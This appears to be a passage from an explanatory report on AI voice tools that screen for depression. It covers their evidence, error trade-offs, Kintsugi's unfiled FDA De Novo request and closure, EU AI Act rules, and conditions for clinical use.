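Prompting the clinician is the least demanding role for a tool because the clinician talks to the patient anyway, but the evidence for it is thin. In the FDA's transcript of a November 2025 advisory meeting, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, describes a clinic that tried the tool over a few hundred visits. A veteran had come about post-traumatic stress, and the tool flagged depression at the first visit. Chang said it would otherwise have taken five or six visits to notice. One patient can't show how often such flags are right. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026),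 in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies and found none that evaluated background voice monitoring during routine care. Only two of the 68 had validated their results on independent data.

Tracking a patient over time requires stable scores. If repeated scores have a typical error of s when a patient's condition hasn't changed, two scores must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s, before the difference is unlikely to be measurement error alone. For the PHQ-8, with a typical error of about 2 points, that is between 5 and 6 points. A voice tool needs its own estimate of s, from recordings made on different days.

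Chang told the meeting that the same clinic also used the scores to compare how many visits each therapist's patients needed before they improved. That use assumes that the tool measures improvement, and Kintsugi's published data can't show that it does. The FDA has accepted a system from Deliberate AI into a pilot programme. The system is meant to measure patients' progress in drug trials from their faces, speech and movement. But Fierce Biotech's *FDA accepts first AI algorithm to drug development tool pilot* calls this an early step, with two more to follow before the measure qualifies.

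### What a second test can and can't correct

A second test can correct a false alarm, but only flagged people take it, so it can't recover a missed case. Suppose Kintsugi's tool gives a clear result to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression. Judged against an interview, its sensitivity would be about 65% and its specificity about 67%, if its errors are independent of the PHQ-9's. Treating the interview as correct gives:

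| Procedure | Depressed people found | Missed | False alarms left | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice tool alone | 65 | 35 | 299 | 0 |
| Voice tool, then PHQ-9 for those flagged | 61 | 39 | 96 | 0 |
| Voice tool, then interview for those flagged | 65 | 35 | 0 | 364 |
| The same, plus interviews for a random tenth of those cleared | 68 | 32 | 0 | 428 |
| PHQ-9 for everyone, then interview for those at the cutoff | 85 | 15 | 0 | 220 |

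Adding the PHQ-9 removes two thirds of the false alarms but leaves four more depressed people undetected, because the questionnaire is also fallible. An interview removes all the false alarms but still leaves 35 depressed people undetected.

Giving all 1,000 people the form finds 20 more depressed people than using the voice tool followed by an interview, and requires 144 fewer interviews. At two minutes each, the forms take about 33 hours of patients' time. At 20 minutes per interview, having fewer interviews saves 48 hours of clinicians' time.

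Interviewing a random tenth of the 636 people whom the tool clears would recover only three or four missed cases. Its main value is as a measurement:

Estimated missed cases = people cleared × (depressed people in the sample ÷ people in the sample)

If 4 of the 64 people in the sample are depressed, the clinic would estimate that the tool missed 40 cases. But the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 95, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 41% to 80%. The clinic would need about 500 such interviews to estimate the share of cleared people who are depressed to within 2 percentage points. It could collect them over several years or pool its results with other clinics.

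### How the FDA treats these tools

Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A new type of device has no such equivalent, so its maker may have to use the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device category and sets "special controls" for it. According to Gupta, these could include clinical testing before sale, a plan for checking performance afterwards, and clear information about risks and proper use.

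The closest precedents are devices for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Canvas Dx analyzes scored videos of a child along with answers to questions about behaviour, and EarliPoint tracks a child's eyes during selected videos. Both give clinicians an indication of whether the child has autism. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, counts six AI autism aids on the FDA's list. QbCheck measures attention and movement in people being assessed for ADHD, but doesn't indicate whether they have it. None of Gupta's examples detects depression, and all are prescription devices that support a clinician's assessment, so they offer little precedent for stand-alone screening.

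The first risks Gupta lists are wrong analyses, poor generalization and users who rely too much on a result or misread it. These can lead to a wrong or late diagnosis, unsuitable treatment or a crisis that nobody notices in time. The advisory committee at the same meeting mainly discussed generative AI therapy, but it also considered an over-the-counter product that would diagnose and treat depression by itself. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials and a way to stop use when the system is uncertain. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) reports that the agency had published no guidance following the meeting by 29 September 2026.

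Companies can sometimes avoid review by claiming less for their products. According to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), the FDA's revised wellness guidance for wearables is based on a product's claims and no longer excludes products merely for measuring a particular body signal. US law also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyzes a "pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", a phrase that could well cover voice recordings.

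Canary Speech (2026) offers its depression tool as clinical decision support and has listed it as in production since January 2026. Under "Regulatory Approval", the company lists only privacy, security and management standards. None of these covers whether the tool detects depression, so a buyer should ask the company which legal basis it relies on.

### Kintsugi's route to closure

Kintsugi met with the FDA for an hour each year from 2022 to 2025 to get advice before filing a De Novo request. According to Kintsugi's slides, the topics moved from the choice of reference standard to the design of the main trial and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The last meeting covered studies of clinical usefulness, precision and how people would operate the device. The trial began in March 2025, with completion planned for November, according to BiotechHunter's listing. Kintsugi intended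 the device for licensed care providers, who would still do their full assessment.

In a November 2025 talk, Chang called the trial for Kintsugi's FDA submission "upcoming", and the FDA's summary also describes the submission as upcoming, so the company had not filed by 6 November. However, one of the slides for the talk refers to the trial "in its FDA De Novo submission", as if Kintsugi had already filed.

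Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory. Chang's farewell letter mentions the De Novo path but no filing or decision. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, a report for The Verge based partly on an interview with Chang, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. Federal government shutdowns had added to the delay. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi never got to file.

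The evidence therefore suggests that Kintsugi never filed a request, and there is no sign that the FDA refused one. The closure reflects the cost of the process and doesn't show whether the tool would have passed. Nico reports in *4 Years in Limbo* that, according to Chang, the process had already cost more than $16 million and would have taken another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

Another company could build on the released model, but it would have to repeat much of the work. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect.

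### The European rules

In the European Union, software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting or monitoring a disease is a medical device. If clinicians use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it falls into risk class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. The same rules cover voice software. Medical Device Network reports that Vox, which analyzes voice recordings for signs of heart failure, was going through EU certification in 2026.

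The AI Act classifies AI medical devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk, which adds duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance is high-risk too.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the high-risk uses it lists by name, including insurance pricing, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers should check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

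The proposal did not change the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's preamble counts sadness as an emotion, and a depression classifier may well work by detecting sadness. When Wiley and colleagues compared the released Kintsugi model's scores with pregnant women's answers, the two highest correlations were with crying and sadness. An employer might still argue that depression itself isn't an emotion, because it is a disorder that lasts for weeks and four of its nine symptoms concern sleep, appetite, energy and movement. The preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions.

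The Commission took the broader view in its guidelines of February 2025. It cited a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education as an example of what remains prohibited, and it interpreted the medical exception narrowly. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but an employer who screened staff by voice would take a serious legal risk. A company doctor who uses a certified device to treat an employee has a better claim to the exception.

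The ban doesn't stop an ordinary clinic from using such a tool on its patients. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data such as the voice or face, so it doesn't cover software that analyses only a transcript. Data protection law still applies in both cases, because a depression score is health data.

### The cost of keeping tools out

Innolitics argues that regulators should count the harm of not having a tool as well as the harm the tool may do, because people who aren't screened gain nothing while they wait for a better test. Chang made the same argument to the FDA, noting that under 4% of US primary care visits include depression screening, so a tool that gave a clear answer to only 65% of patients would still reach about 15 times as many people as screening does now.

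That comparison counts answers, including wrong ones. Chang's slide mentions a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. With those values, and with the PHQ-9's usual accuracy against an interview, 1,000 patients of whom 100 are depressed would give:

| Policy | Depressed people found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 for 4% of patients | 3 | 5 |
| Voice tool for everyone, with a clear answer for 65% | 49 | 146 |
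| PHQ-9 for 57% of patients | 49 | 77 |

The objection is reasonable, because the voice tool finds 14 times as many depressed people as current screening. But it also raises 27 times as many false alarms. A clinic could find as many depressed people, with about half the voice tool's false alarms, by giving the form to 57% of its patients. The case for the voice tool is therefore strongest in clinics that have tried to use the form and failed.

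Looser rules might not bring tools to people who are never screened. Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023 despite having three FDA-authorized digital treatments. Innolitics blames the gap between what the FDA asks for and what insurers want. Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told the advisory meeting that payers look for measurable outcomes, lasting use and eventual savings in everyday care.

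Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, proposes a smaller study before a tool is sold and continuous collection of evidence afterwards. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen objected at the meeting that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Early, limited use seems defensible if the tool only prompts clinicians to look further, provided that they still ask every patient about mood and the clinic measures what the tool misses. It is much harder to defend if clinicians stop asking about depression after a negative result.

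### Conditions for use

A clinic should first run the tool on its own patients, without showing clinicians the scores, and compare the results with semistructured interviews. The comparison needs about 100 depressed people in each group, such as men and women, so small clinics will have to pool their results. The test must use the clinic's own microphones and the kind of conversation it would record. The model card for the released *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* limits it to recordings of a single voice speaking English, although Chang described Kintsugi's tool as "language-agnostic". A clinic that records whole visits would have to separate the patient's voice from the clinician's and test that step too.

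Before this test, the clinic should write down the threshold, the software version, the minimum amount of speech and what happens to people without a clear result. The obvious choice is to give those people the PHQ-9. If the clinic changes the threshold afterwards, it needs to test the new one on new patients.

Follow-up capacity limits how many people the clinic can screen. At the error rates in the two-stage example, 200 clear results a week produce about 73 flags, which take 24 hours to assess at 20 minutes each. A clinic with 10 hours a week for assessments can assess 30 people, so it should screen about 80 a week. It also needs somewhere to refer people found to be depressed, and a clinician available the same day for anyone at risk of suicide.

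Patients must know that software is analysing their voice. Chang presented being "invisible to the patient" as an advantage of Kintsugi's tool, whereas Canary Speech's instructions require the clinician to obtain informed consent to the recording. Patients should be asked to consent to the depression score as well as the recording, be told who will see the score, and be able to refuse without affecting their care. Someone who agrees to a health check hasn't agreed to let the clinic use the result to rank its therapists, or to let an insurer see it.

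The clinic should also keep a record of missed cases, including patients diagnosed with depression soon after a negative result. These diagnoses aren't enough, because clinicians who trust the tool may stop asking about mood. They would then find fewer of the missed cases, and the record would look better. Interviewing a random sample of patients with negative results avoids this problem.

Finally, the clinic needs to agree on a rule for withdrawing the tool before anyone gets used to it. A clinic that wants a sensitivity of 70% might decide to stop using the tool if it detects 60 or fewer of 100 depressed patients. At 60, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 50% to 69%, so the tool has almost certainly fallen short. But a tool with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass this test nearly half the time. Requiring at least 70 detections out of 100 is stricter and makes a true sensitivity below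 60% unlikely. The clinic should apply the rule to men and women separately. After a software update or a change of recording equipment, it should suspend the tool until the test has been repeated.
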